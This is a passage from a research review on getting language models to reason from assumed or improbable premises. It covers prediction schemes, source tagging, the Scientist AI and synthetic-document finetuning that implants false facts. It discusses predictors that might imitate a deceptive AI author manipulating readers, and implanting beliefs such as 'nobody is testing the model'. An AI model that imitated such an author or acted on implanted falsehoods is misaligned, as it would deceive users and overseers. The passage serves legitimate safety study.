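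The method works only as well as the labellers do, though. If they cannot set aside their disbelief in the ceramic and keep answering "aluminium", the model will learn to do the same. Training is also unlikely to reveal rare failures. In a comment on Christiano's post, Daniel Kokotajlo described a model that learns from N answers and then has to give 10N more. If each answer has a 1/(10N) chance of being catastrophic, the model has about a 90% chance of giving no catastrophic answers in training and about a 63% chance of giving at least one in use. Christiano agreed that the method guarantees only average quality, and that something else has to deal with failures too rare to appear in training.

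Christiano notes that the model need only be accurate for texts close to the current z, which also limits how far the planner can vary her assumptions. If she later replaces the ceramic with a battery that never wears out, the new list may be unlike anything in the human judgements. The model might still treat the list as true, or it might go back to inferring who wrote it, as in pre-training. She would need new human judgements on that list to find out which.

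### Too many claims to judge

A few pages of text will not make people better forecasters than a network trained on billions of examples, so Christiano imagines that z could grow to the size of a library. Nobody could read all of it, so two AI systems would debate what to predict about x, assuming that everything in z is true, and each would quote short passages to a human judge. Because models would do most of the reading, their developers would have to make sure that the debaters, and not only the judge, assume z is true.

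Someone also has to estimate how plausible the library is. A commenter on Barnes's post objected that nobody knows, even in theory, how to assign a prior to a conjunction of many big claims, because the claims may interact in complicated ways. Even if the claims are independent, a thousand of them, each 99% certain, have only a 0.004% chance of all being true.

The reply was that people only have to judge, with help from AI systems, whether a change makes z more or less plausible, and don't have to calculate the prior. Christiano similarly says that a ratio between two texts is enough for the search. This deals with the tiny probabilities but not with the interactions. Suppose z contains three claims, each that a utility will build a different power line, and the utility can afford any two of the lines but not all three. Someone who checks the claims in pairs will find nothing wrong, although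 the three cannot all be true. In a library, such conflicts might involve hundreds of claims. The objection about interactions therefore seems to me the more serious of the two for judging z as a whole, but much less serious for using z, since a single question may need only a few passages.

Ordinary prose may also be the wrong form for much of what a network learns. Barnes suggests letting z be a neural network with written notes on its parts, such as a note that neuron 327 detects dog ears. A person who assumes that the notes are correct can label photos by running the network. But if a note wrongly called a snow detector a husky detector, the network would do just as well on D, and people would have to catch the error by noticing that neither ears nor fur affected the detector. In a later comment, Christiano expects z to be about as large as the network it competes with, and he worries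 that finding such a z may only restate the original problem. Barnes calls the scheme more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

### When an AI is the likeliest author

In the earlier examples, the most likely author of a list of surprising claims was a fabricator. A user can make a fabricator less likely by adding evidence that the claims are correct. But if people could not have worked out the claims, this evidence makes a non-human author more likely. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with chess. In 1990, the record of an exceptionally strong game most likely came from exceptional human players. By 2022, a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer.

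The same thing can happen to z. In the invented example below, independent checks confirm a list with probability 1/2 if a careful human or an AI wrote it, and with probability 1/10,000 if a fabricator did.

| Author | Share of all authors | Chance of writing the list | Probability after reading it | Probability after checks confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful human | 94% | 1 in a billion | 1.5% | 8.6% |
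| Fabricator | 5% | 1 in a million | 82% | 0.1% |
| AI | 1% | 1 in a million | 16% | 91% |

The checks nearly rule out the fabricator, but they don't help distinguish the human from the AI, so the AI remains about eleven times as likely as the human. A model that inferred a machine author for the best z would be right, because a search produced that text. But this wouldn't help the planner, who wants to know what follows from the list and doesn't need more text like it.

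Hubinger and colleagues worry most about the inferred author's aims. Suppose a user asks a model for a complete solution to AI safety, dated a year from now. People are unlikely to find one so quickly, so the model might infer that a deceptive AI wrote the document to manipulate its readers, and then write what such an AI would write. The model can represent this possibility even if its training data contains no text by such an AI. It also doesn't have to be very capable. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher doing their best to act as a malign superintelligence would, whose advice it would be unwise to trust.

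They also point out that asking for text from the predicted future is fairly safe if dangerous AI systems are unlikely to exist in that future, but in that case there was less danger to begin with. If such systems are likely to exist, the predictor is likely to imitate them.

Their only example of a model naming an AI author is much tamer. GPT-3.5 wrote a bland article called "The future of AI" and ended it by saying that the writer was an AI. When the question of authorship came at the start of the article, the model gave the author's name as "Sophia" instead. They suggest that the model may have recognised its own output as typical AI writing, or that such a line at the end of an article mostly occurs when the author is an AI. Post-training could also have taught the model to call itself an AI. When they tried again later, they got different text.

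A human could have written an article this good, so the example doesn't test the argument from chess. It suggests a more ordinary risk. As AI-written text becomes more common in training data, which the authors expected in 2023, a model may infer an AI author from style alone and continue with an average AI article. The planner would then get a smooth summary of the usual opinions about power grids. The example gives no evidence about whether a model would go further and imitate hidden aims, which depends on how it represents authors.

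### Remedies in the prompt

One remedy is to date the document to before capable AI systems existed, since it must then have a human author. Developers could train a model only on old text and ask it about the years just after, but Hubinger and colleagues note that this throws away a lot of data. They also consider training on everything and then asking about an altered past, such as one with a nuclear war in 2020. But a model trained on data up to 2022 would have learned that the war didn't happen, and might treat the prompt as fiction. Asking only about the near future leaves less time for anyone to build a dangerous AI, but also less time for people to make the discovery. An early date would make matters worse for z if the list drew on data that nobody had collected by then.

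Trusted sources are a better defence against parody. A post called "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" might be an April Fools' joke, so the user can add observations that the post was online on several days, that experts analysed it in detail and that researchers signed statements supporting it. The authors think enough such evidence will solve the problem of fiction. But that evidence may not rule out an AI that could have faked it. Let M be the event that such an AI already exists, and O everything the prompt shows. If P(M) is one in a thousand, P(O | not M) is one in a million and the AI would certainly arrange for O to appear, then by Bayes' rule P(M | O) is 99.9%. On these assumptions, more impressive endorsements would make O even less likely without the AI, and so make the AI more likely. The authors conclude that it is unsafe to ask for anything less probable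 than the existence of such an AI.

This conclusion depends heavily on P(O | M) being close to 1. They defend that value by supposing that the AI knows which observations users will choose and can arrange the world to match. If the AI would produce O with probability one in a thousand, P(M | O) falls to 50%, and at one in a million it stays at 0.1%. They accept that the limit moves with this probability. The AI seems less likely to target a planner's private list about ceramics than a famous open problem in AI safety.

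Metadata such as web addresses could make sources and dates harder to misread. If developers inserted these labels at random points in each training document, a user could check directly what sort of document the model takes z to be by typing the start of a label after z and seeing which source the model fills in. The authors advise never training on false labels, so that the labels stay trustworthy. A user could still put a false label in a prompt, and this should work if the model has learned to predict only its training data. If it has learned to predict any text that looks similar, it may treat the label as part of somebody's prompt.

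Someone might well type a list of improbable claims followed by a question into a language model, and training data contain such prompts. A model might therefore continue the planner's list with more assumptions or a longer question. Hubinger and colleagues think developers will have to solve this problem anyway, because a model that only extends prompts is of little use. A heading that names a trusted source may also fail to hide that a machine wrote the text. If the signs of an AI author are in the wording itself, as *Represented but misread* reports, the heading won't remove them.

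Other prompts are meant to change the world that the model predicts. A user could describe a disaster that destroyed the factories that make computer chips, so that nobody could build powerful AI afterwards. This does not rule out an AI author built before the disaster. The user could instead report that all the major laboratories had adopted a safe way of building AI, so that any AI author would at least mean well. The user would then need some idea of which methods are safe, and each extra report makes the prompt less probable.

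Developers could also remove AI-written text from the training data, hoping that the model learns never to predict an AI author. Hubinger and colleagues see several weaknesses in this approach. If any AI text gets through the filter, the data no longer support the rule "never predict an AI". Nobody knows how to ensure that a model learns this rule rather than another that fits the same data. And a sufficiently capable AI could persuade people to write what it wants, and that text would pass the filter because humans wrote it.

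A user can also divide a large request into smaller ones, each of which a person could plausibly have answered, and run them separately. The paper warns against feeding the answers back in as the start of the next prompt, because a year's worth of research is less likely to appear overnight than over a year. However, if each separate run has an independent 1% chance of imitating a deceptive AI, the chance that at least one of a hundred runs does so is about 63%.

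Their last suggestion is to ask for less by ranking prompts from most to least probable, trying them in that order and stopping when the answers no longer improve. Going further adds risk without adding anything useful. They think careful prompts might match the best work any conceivable group of people could do, but not safely exceed it. A z that only summarises what a very large team could have found by reading all of D might fall within this limit. If z contains things no such team could have found, none of these prompts gives the model a human author to predict.

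## Training on text with known or labelled sources

Nobody knows who wrote most of the text that a base model learns from, so it is hard to check what the model infers about an author. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating the training text themselves and choosing what its authors believe. Developers can also label ordinary text. Most labels would describe the source, but a label could also distinguish facts from things that somebody merely said. If a model learned that difference, someone could have it assume that claims are true without implying that anyone wrote them.

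### An encyclopedia by authors who disagree

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, invented a small world described by propositions, such as that cats are mammals. Type A authors believe one set of propositions, type B authors believe a different set, and type O authors believe both sets, even where the sets contradict each other. Each type writes a third of an encyclopedia, and each article lists ten propositions that its single author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small LSTM on them. An LSTM is an older type of neural network that reads text in order and keeps a running summary called the hidden state. The articles did not name or otherwise label their authors.

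Andreas then sampled new articles from the network. Of these, 31% fitted a type A author, 33% fitted a type B author and 36% fitted only a type O author. The network had learned to write each article as a single author, although two of its articles could contradict each other. A simple classifier could predict the author's type from the hidden state at the fifth token, with 98% accuracy on new articles.

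It could hardly have done better. Suppose that sets A and B are equally large and share nothing, and that each token is one proposition. The only articles that can then mislead a reader are those by type O authors who happen to draw their first five propositions from the same set. This has a probability of 2 · (1/2)⁵ = 1/16, so the best possible accuracy is

(1 + 1 + 15/16) / 3 ≈ 97.9%

On these assumptions, the hidden state kept nearly all the evidence about the author that five propositions can give. The network also used this information. When Andreas started it from the average hidden state of type A articles, it produced type A text 89% of the time and type O text otherwise.

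If set A contained the claim that the ceramic works and set B the claim that it doesn't, the network could continue the first claim only with other things that type A or type O authors believe. It could not predict what would follow if the ceramic really worked, because the encyclopedia's text depends only on what its authors believe. Andreas concludes that the network as a whole has no coherent beliefs about the world, though it can act like an author who has them.

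Real text has some of the same structure. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and others trained an LSTM on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. A single number in its hidden state indicated with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive or negative. That number reflects the reviewer's opinion of the product, which may not match the product's quality. Andreas also notes that real authors write for a purpose rather than listing random facts, and that the language models of the time still contradicted themselves within a single document.

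### When truthful authors resemble each other

Joshi and colleagues created a set of equations by invented authors, who could be right or wrong. The equations use made-up operators, and the researchers randomly assigned each operator a true meaning and a false one. If an operator's true meaning is addition and its false meaning is subtraction, an author who applies it to 3 and 2 may write 5 or 1. Every equation starts with a token that names its author. Truthful authors use the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and untruthful authors use it at most 20% of the time.

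The researchers trained small models on equations by seven authors. In the training data, three authors used all four operators. The other four used only three, so the model had to guess how they would use the fourth. In one version of the data, two of the first three authors were truthful about every operator and the third about none. The model then completed the other four authors' equations with the fourth operator. It gave mostly true answers for authors who were truthful about the other three operators, and mostly false answers for authors who were untruthful about them.

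In another version, each fully observed author was truthful about only two operators, with little overlap between authors. The model saw true answers for every operator, but no group of authors was truthful about all of them. It gave false answers even for the most truthful new author, because the most similar fully observed author used the false meaning of the fourth operator. Truthfulness carried over to a new topic only when truthful authors formed a recognisable group.

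However, these equations do not determine which meaning is true. The model would have received the same kind of text if the researchers had swapped "true" and "false" in their notes. It learned which authors agree with each other, while the researchers knew which group was right. In real text, measurements and successful predictions may help a model distinguish the groups, but people who share a mistake also resemble each other.

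Joshi and colleagues also tested whether the model worked out an answer before or after choosing a kind of author. They trained simple classifiers to read both possible answers from its activations just before it wrote one. The classifiers recovered the true answer in 92% to 100% of cases and the false one in 79% to 96%, whichever kind of author the equation named. Classifiers for the answer to an unrelated operation did much worse, at 45% to 48% and about 25% in the matching comparisons. This suggests the model computed both answers and then picked the one that suited the author. If large models did the same, they might compute what follows from a working ceramic and still write what a sceptic would say.

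The same researchers trained Alpaca, an early assistant model, on questions that people often answer with a popular misconception. Training on true answers raised its share of truthful answers to other questions from 39% to 74%, and training on false answers lowered it to 10%. These figures come from an automatic judge, while human judges found a rise from 32% to 58%. Training on ordinary trivia did not make the model more truthful, so practice at answering questions cannot explain the improvement.

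On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, training on true answers raised the share of truthful answers only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while training on false answers cut it to 31%. The researchers also warn that "no" is often the right answer in the main set, which a model could learn without learning anything about truthful authors. The evidence that the effect of training carries over to other topics is therefore stronger for false answers than for true ones.

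Their test used only the activations from the question to predict whether the model's answer would be truthful. It became more accurate as the model read more of the question, but its best score was only about 65% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Because the model had not yet written an answer, the researchers suggest that the activations reflect the question's style or a false assumption in it. If so, the way the planner phrases her question already affects what kind of author the model predicts.

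### Tags for reliable sources

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether a source's past reliability affects how much a language model learns from it during training. They replaced the names of 4,000 famous people with random aliases. A definition such as "xyz Cleopatra" meant that xyz stood for Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two tags, both random strings.

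In the first stage, the researchers trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on definitions of aliases, together with questions and answers about them. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, while those with the unreliable tag never did. For example, if a reliable definition identified xyz as Cleopatra, the answers described xyz as a queen. In the second stage, they trained the model on definitions of new aliases, all correct, without any questions. The model then answered questions about these aliases better if their definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically clear over 20 repetitions, and it was larger when the researchers asked directly whom an alias stood for.

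The definitions and the questions were in separate documents, so this is a stricter test than having the model continue an author's own claims. It resembles checking how the grid operator's catalogue describes the ceramic. The model used the definition in a new document, as someone who assumes a claim true would want it to. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this internalizing a claim.

They also made the tags less reliable. When the tags were unrelated to accuracy, the model ignored them and relied more on definitions that agreed with the answers. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model learned to rely more on a definition's source than on the evidence in the answers. It internalized wrong definitions with the mostly reliable tag more than right definitions with the mostly unreliable one.

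The model did not ignore definitions that carried an unreliable tag. In the first stage, misleading definitions left it slightly worse at answering questions than no definitions at all. Similarly, in later finetuning experiments, models absorbed claims despite written warnings that the claims were false. When the researchers asked whom an alias stood for, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. It may have mostly learned to discount the unreliable source, but the researchers could not explain the result, which disappeared when they combined the two stages.

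One possible explanation for the main effect is a similarity between training updates. After the first stage, training on a definition with the reliable tag changed the model's parameters in a direction more like the update from the matching questions, so learning the definition also changed the model's answers. The researchers measured this similarity but could not establish what produced it.

The model also does not seem to retrieve the source of a claim. The researchers could not recover a definition's tag from the model's activations when it answered a question, at least with their usual word order. The source appears to affect how much the model learns, and the model may then keep the claim without a record of where it came from. If a source later turned out to be a fabricator, a human reader who remembered the source could discount everything it said, but such a model would have trouble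 correcting itself.

Putting a definition in the prompt let the model use it for the next question but did not produce the learned difference between sources, so the planner would have to train the model further on her claims, with a tag it had already learned to treat as reliable from other text. Even that might not work, because the aliases were new to the model, while the claim about the ceramic conflicts with much of what it has read. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that their data are artificial, and that conspiracy theories which support each other could teach a model to rely on the wrong sources. The effect grew with model size and first became noticeable at about one billion parameters.

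### Labelling part of the data

Developers know details such as the author, date and type of publication for many real documents. A proposal on a research forum would have them write these details in a fixed format wherever they have them, and leave the rest of the data unlabelled. They would also separate the text from a query about it, so that the model could predict the date when given an article and the query "date", or predict an article when given a date and a query for text.

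The argument for this training is that models already learn a great deal about the world by predicting text, but users lack a dependable way to ask for that knowledge. With a fixed format for labels, the model would have less room to guess from layout and omissions than it does with a typed heading.

Developers can also check the model by asking in both directions. In the earlier example, there was an 85% probability that a fabricator had written the claim about the ceramic. Suppose a model writes that claim as often as it should for each kind of author but, when shown the claim, puts the probability of a fabricator at 40%. These two answers are inconsistent, and training could penalise the inconsistency. That would force the model to use the same information about authors in both directions.

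If only some documents have author labels, and most of those are academic papers, a model may learn to write academic prose whenever it is given an author label. The proposal's remedy is to estimate missing labels during training, so that the presence of a label carries no information. A model that can predict what physicists write and what people wrote in 1911 will not automatically be able to predict what physicists wrote in 1911, so developers would need to train it on combinations of labels. Even fully labelled training data contains no articles from 2040, so a model asked for one might still draw on science fiction.

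The proposal also distinguishes answers that should depend on wording from answers that should not. If a user rewrites a story, the answer to who left the house first should stay the same, but the answer to what the reader learns first may change. Training a model to give the same answer to every paraphrase would bring it closer to using the content of a text. This would help the planner if the model changed its forecast because her list read like an advertisement. But paraphrasing a false claim does not make it true, and a sober version of her list would still have an author. Labels for author and date let her choose whose claims to condition on, but she still conditions on somebody having made them.

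### Facts and communication acts

Bengio and colleagues propose a label for exactly this difference. Their system, the Scientist AI, is built around a predictor that works with statements that are either true or false. It takes a statement x as context and a statement y as a question, and returns a probability Q(y | x). According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, this predictor learns to give well-calibrated probabilities that statements are true. (Calibrated means that statements given a probability of 70% turn out true about 70% of the time.) Its training aims at

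P_n(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D_n)

where P₀ is a broad prior over ways the world could be and D_n is a dataset of n labelled records.

Bengio and colleagues call the labelling epistemic contextualization. A record counts as a factual observation only if it gives a directly measured value, the output of a computation somebody ran, or a proven statement. Nearly everything else is labelled as a communication act, with its source, venue and date. For example, "Hello!" is neither true nor false, so it is recorded as "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'", which is either true or false. Opinions are also labelled this way, as are scientific theories that are only reported in the data.

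Outside science and mathematics, almost all the data would be communication acts, so the predictor might never learn what it means for a claim about cable prices to be true. To prevent this, the design adds a second model, the Explainer, which proposes hidden statements that could account for a record. If a website stated that the ceramic works, the Explainer must include "the ceramic works" among its proposals, in the same plain form used for facts in the data, which the paper calls factual syntax. The predictor gives this hidden statement a probability, and training adjusts that probability according to how well the statement helps explain the records. Factual syntax therefore covers both observed facts and unconfirmed hypotheses.

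The planner could now choose what to condition on. The table uses the numbers from the earlier examples to show what a perfect predictor would predict about the ceramic.

| What the planner puts in the context | Probability that the ceramic works |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% |
| An author wrote that the ceramic works | 8.5% |
| The same author also wrote that a cheap battery never wears out | 1.2% |
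| The ceramic works | 100% |
| The ceramic works and the battery never wears out | 100% |

A longer list of facts no longer makes each item less credible, because there is no author to suspect. This also solves the problem of the trade magazine. Given "the ceramic works" as context, the predictor should give the wire a probability of 50%, not the 80% that would be right for a reader of the magazine. The planner could also ask how likely ceramic lines are to dominate by 2040 and get a number, whereas a base model would have written "probably" in nearly every sample.

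Someone who studies websites full of miracle inventions could still use the predictor to estimate what a website is likely to say next, by putting the website's statement in the context. Bengio and colleagues argue that this method can in principle recover ordinary next-token prediction.

### What a factual premise leaves open

A predictor that assumes a claim also conditions on all of its data, so it can still infer explanations that fit both. If the ceramic works but no laboratory has reported it, there must be a reason for the lack of reports. The discovery might be very recent, or a company might be keeping it secret. The retired electrician's story could therefore return as one of several possibilities. The planner can reduce the story's influence by adding facts to her context, for instance that three laboratories confirm the ceramic in 2028.

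Sometimes the premises in a context cannot all be true, like the earlier claims about three power lines of which the utility could afford only two. The posterior is then undefined, because Bayes' rule would divide by zero. A trained predictor would still compute a number between 0 and 1, and a reader could not tell from that number that the premises contradict each other.

The argument that the predictor is accurate is also weakest for improbable premises. Bengio and colleagues argue that, with enough computation, serious errors become rare among the questions users ask, but they accept that the predictor may still be overconfident on unusual questions. A question that assumes a room-temperature superconductor is unusual, and the data contain no outcomes from a world with such a material to correct the answer. The format also limits the length of a context, so a library of claims like Christiano's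 z would not fit.

### Whether factual syntax would mean truth

All of this depends on the predictor reading "the ceramic works" as a statement about the ceramic. The predictor might instead learn to read it as "reliable people say that the ceramic works". Both readings give the same answer for most statements, so a predictor with the wrong reading could still do well in training.

Bengio and colleagues address this with two assumptions. The first is that hidden facts will be central to the best explanations of the data, because a single fact can explain what many people say in many places. The second is that, with enough labelled data and computation, the predictor will cover the intended meaning of the statements users care about. They present both as premises to be tested and support them with informal arguments.

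The argument from explanation can support a common cause for many reports without showing that the cause is the truth of the claim. Suppose that ten newspapers report the ceramic. If each invented the story separately with probability 0.5%, the chance that all ten did so is about 1 in 10²³. If the ceramic works with probability 1%, and each paper would then report it with probability 1/2, the chance of a working ceramic followed by ten reports is about 1 in 100,000. A shared cause is therefore a much better explanation than ten separate inventions. But a false press release would explain the reports equally well if it was as likely beforehand as a working ceramic and papers were as likely to report it.

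They answer that a hidden statement must also fit everything connected with it, including measurements, translations, logical consequences and claims that contradict it. A misreading that fits the newspapers would fail to fit something else, or would need a more complicated description. This argument is persuasive for subjects with many measurements, where "experts say so" and "it is so" sometimes lead to different predictions. It is much less persuasive where nearly all the evidence is what people say, and the effects of a future technology on the power grid are closer to that case.

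Measurements can mislead, as the camera in the vault can. A voltmeter with a loose wire can read zero even if the ceramic resists current. Recording that the resistance was zero would then put a false fact in the dataset, while recording that the meter read zero would be true but would leave the predictor to infer the resistance. The formal argument assumes that the dataset contains only true observations. Bengio and colleagues expect rare labelling errors and recommend checking the data and having the system abstain when it is uncertain. They also say they have only partly solved the problem of getting a model to report what it represents internally.

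Labelling the text is another difficulty, because the paper gives requirements for it but no algorithm. A labelling program would have to decide, billions of times, whether a sentence reports a measurement or somebody's account of one, and who made the claim when an article quotes a press release that quotes a scientist. Some mistakes would label rumours as facts. The proposed default, which treats doubtful records as communication acts, avoids most of these mistakes but leaves fewer facts from which the predictor could learn what factual syntax means.

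In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker Nvidia had donated computing resources, which LawZero called essential for training and evaluating core parts of the Scientist AI at scale. The design does not start from an existing language model, but Bengio and colleagues suggest that somebody could finetune one on labelled data and compare the results, which would be much cheaper.

They also describe tests that a working system should pass. One test is to ask about the same claim both as a fact and as something that a source said, while varying the wording, language and subject, and including some subjects for which the training data contained almost only communication acts. The planner's question would be a good test case. If the forecast for 2040 is the same whether the context says that the ceramic works or that an unknown website said so, the predictor has not learned to distinguish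 a fact from a source's statement.

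## Experiments that put claims in the prompt

An assistant that plans a power grid around the ceramic may have accepted that the ceramic works, or it may only be going along with the user, and the plan can be the same in both cases. Researchers have tried to distinguish these cases by asking the model about distant consequences of a claim, arguing against the claim, and checking the model's activations. Most of the experiments below used assistants, and a base model might respond differently.

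### Three ways to implant a false fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared three methods of getting a model to accept something false. Their main model was Meta's assistant Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They call the unedited version the "base model", although it had already gone through post-training. They chose 24 false facts in four groups. The cutoff in the table is the date the model's training data ends.

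| Group | Example | Conflict with what the model has learned |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Contradicts basic science or history |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Contradicts specialist knowledge |
| Before the cutoff | A golfer turned down a new league in 2022 | Contradicts news reports |
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to the BRICS group in January 2025 | None |

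For each fact, they used a several-paragraph description of a world where it is true. A bare claim leaves too much open. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, the year might have a different length, or some mechanism might keep it the same. The claim about the ceramic also leaves open whether anyone can make wire from it.

For prompting, they had Claude 4.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic assistant, write 20 system prompts that were as convincing as possible, and they kept the one that worked best on one of their tests. (A system prompt is text that a developer places before the conversation.)

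For direct editing, the researchers used AlphaEdit, which changes the model's weights so that the activations representing a subject, such as the best temperature for baking a cake, lead to 450°F instead of 350°F. Each edit handles one short association, so they had to split each description into many single-sentence edits.

The remaining method was synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which trains the model further on generated documents that all presuppose the fact. A language model lists types of document, such as news articles and textbook chapters, then generates ideas for each type, writes the documents and revises them. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, which cost roughly $80 per fact. They trained Llama to predict this text as in pre-training. They also mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and started every synthetic document with the same marker,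 which the model was not trained to predict. Without these precautions, the finetuned model tended to bring up the fact in unrelated conversations.

A perfect predictor would have good reason to respond more strongly to SDF than to a system prompt, because the prompt is one text and the synthetic documents look like thousands of reports by different people. But the finetuned models did not seem to weigh the credibility of those sources. The researchers rewrote the documents to cite famous institutions, invented ones, or none, and it made no clear difference. Whether the documents were consistent with each other and stated the fact plainly mattered more. This may not conflict with the experiment in which a model learned to rely on tagged sources, because those tags had a record of being right or wrong. Here every document supported the same story, so the training data contained no examples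 of a source being wrong.

### Using a fact and defending it

The first tests measured whether a model would use the fact without being asked about it. For the cake fact, the model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery kitchen, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. Another assistant, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the false version of the world better than the true one. The researchers left out ambiguous answers.

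Prompted models and SDF models both used the facts at high rates, although less often for egregious facts in practical tasks, while the edited models mostly did not use them. The unedited model also scored high on events after the cutoff. The researchers had picked surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, so the model would have guessed the false version, in which nothing happened, anyway. We can therefore learn little about any of the methods from the results for these events.

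The planner wants a model to keep using her premise through several steps of reasoning. A system prompt was enough to make a large assistant do that, which is encouraging for her.

The next tests challenged the fact. In one, the system prompt told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer "according to what you actually believe". In another, the model had to find the errors in a text that assumed the fact. In a third, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the fact for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the fact, while SDF models mostly kept it, and some tried to persuade Claude 4 Sonnet by citing details from the synthetic documents. SDF models kept egregious facts less reliably and were sometimes inconsistent. One used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

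More reasoning did not help the SDF models find their errors. Slocum and colleagues repeated the training on six of the facts with Qwen3-32B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They told it to look for contradictions and let it write up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning, after which it began to repeat itself. None of their four ways of lengthening the reasoning consistently lowered the model's acceptance of the facts. In one transcript, the model wrote that 350°F is the common advice but still chose 450°F.

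How well SDF worked depended on the fact's prior, meaning how probable the original model found the false answer before any training. This prior accounted for roughly 60% of the variation between facts on most tests. Models usually began to accept a fact after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, but egregious facts benefited from more. For one egregious fact, the share of answers consistent with it fell from 80% to 50% when the researchers trained for just as long on only 2,000 distinct documents. The claim about the ceramic would probably be one of the harder facts.

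They also gave the SDF models the persuasive system prompt. This slightly increased acceptance of subtle facts and events before the cutoff, but significantly lowered acceptance of egregious facts. If the models had simply added up the evidence for a fact, another text supporting it should not have lowered acceptance. Perhaps insisting on an absurd claim in the prompt makes a sceptical answer more likely, as a list of miracles would, though the experiment did not test that explanation.

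The researchers also used truth probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true. With ordinary probes, trained on general knowledge, prompting worked about as well as SDF. The probes usually rated the implanted version of a fact true and the original version false, except for the most egregious facts. So these probes can rate a claim in the prompt as true even though the model will abandon it in an argument.

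The researchers then built stricter probes for a smaller Llama model, training them on true and false implanted facts and testing them on a fact they had not seen. These probes detected most of the false facts. They missed only facts implanted by SDF: all those dated after the cutoff and three of the five from just before it. One of the probes had learned, in part, to respond to hypothetical scenarios, which suggests that the model may represent some implanted facts somewhat like hypotheses. But the synthetic documents also used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have been responding to those words.

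### Ten examples of going along

In a smaller replication with the same Llama assistant, prompting had a much larger effect. The replication used one false fact, that honey spoils quickly because it contains so much sugar, and four tests of 50 questions each. Two tests were multiple choice, one with the correct answer among the options and one without it. The third used open questions, and in the fourth the model had to choose between the true and false versions after comparing them. The unedited model almost never accepted the false fact. After SDF with 10,000 documents, it did so in roughly half to three quarters of its answers, depending on the test.

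When the system prompt only stated the false fact, the model did poorly on every test except the multiple-choice one that omitted the correct answer. The experimenter then added ten worked examples, each with a different false fact followed by a question and an answer that accepted it. When the examples were common misconceptions, such as that the Great Wall of China is visible from space, the model did much better on open questions but not on multiple choice that included the correct answer. When they were blatant falsehoods, such as that the Pacific Ocean is smaller than Lake Superior, the prompted model beat the SDF model on all four tests. The model scored 100% on all four when it was simply told to pretend that the fact was true.

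None of the ten examples contained evidence about honey, so they could not have made the fact more probable to a careful reader. They did show how the assistant in this conversation responds to a false premise. The difference between the two sets of examples fits this reading, because an assistant that says the Great Wall is visible from space may just be wrong, while one that accepts that the Pacific is tiny must be following its prompt and will probably do the same for honey.

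Slocum and colleagues tried a related prompt with 20 earlier exchanges. The assistant accepted the implanted fact in eight of them and gave true answers about other things in the other twelve. This prompt worked better than pasting in the description of the false world, but not as well as their best system prompt. The twelve true answers showed an assistant that is normally accurate, whereas the examples in the honey experiment all showed one that accepts whatever it is told. That may partly explain the different results, although the facts and tests also differed.

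Slocum and colleagues also tested an instruction to pretend. It worked well on direct questions and multiple choice but poorly when the model had to scrutinise its own answers. In the honey experiment, the same kind of instruction still scored at or near 100% when the system prompt also warned that the model had been finetuned on something false. The difference in wording probably explains the different results. An instruction to pretend already implies that the fact is false, so the warning adds nothing. Slocum and colleagues also told the model to answer according to what it actually believed, which amounts to telling it to stop pretending.

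In a further test, pretending could seriously harm the user. The false fact was that bleach is a good sports drink, and the user was plainly about to drink it undiluted. The instruction to pretend now succeeded only about 20% of the time. That was still the highest score, above SDF's, but the SDF model had not learned this fact well, so its low score can't show whether a model that really accepted the fact would have given the dangerous advice.

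### Whether the planner needs belief

Slocum and colleagues want to implant beliefs for safety research, where a model that only pretends to believe something could spoil an experiment. For example, a researcher might want a model to accept that nobody is testing it. The planner only needs the model to suppose that the ceramic works while she asks about it, as the people in Christiano's scheme take z on faith.

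For her, a model has not necessarily failed if it drops the premise when asked what it actually believes. An engineer who had designed a grid around the ceramic might also tell a colleague, if asked, that she doubts it exists. The prompted models may likewise have given the claim a low probability throughout while answering as if it were true. The pressure tests show that prompting did not produce lasting belief, but they don't show that the models did a poor job of assuming the claim true.

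She still benefits somewhat from a model that keeps assuming the ceramic exists when questioned. She might ask in passing whether aluminium would be cheaper, and a model that took this as a challenge to the assumption could drop it without telling her. Only half of her plan would then assume the ceramic exists.

The tests of wider use come closer to her needs, but they are easy to pass because the judge only decides which of two worlds an answer fits better. A model that wrote "ceramic" wherever cables came up would pass, even if it got costs and construction times badly wrong. A harder test could state a real event from after the cutoff in the prompt, ask for probabilities of several possible consequences, and compare these with what happened. Over many events, the scores would show whether the model can work out what follows from a premise it did not expect. The cake fact can't be used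 this way because nobody can observe bakeries' maintenance budgets in a world where cakes bake at 450°F.

### Training a model to accept tagged facts

SDF needs a new training run for every set of facts, so a planner comparing twenty premises would need twenty runs. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model that accepts any fact placed between special tags in the system prompt. They mainly used Qwen3-8B, a small assistant model.

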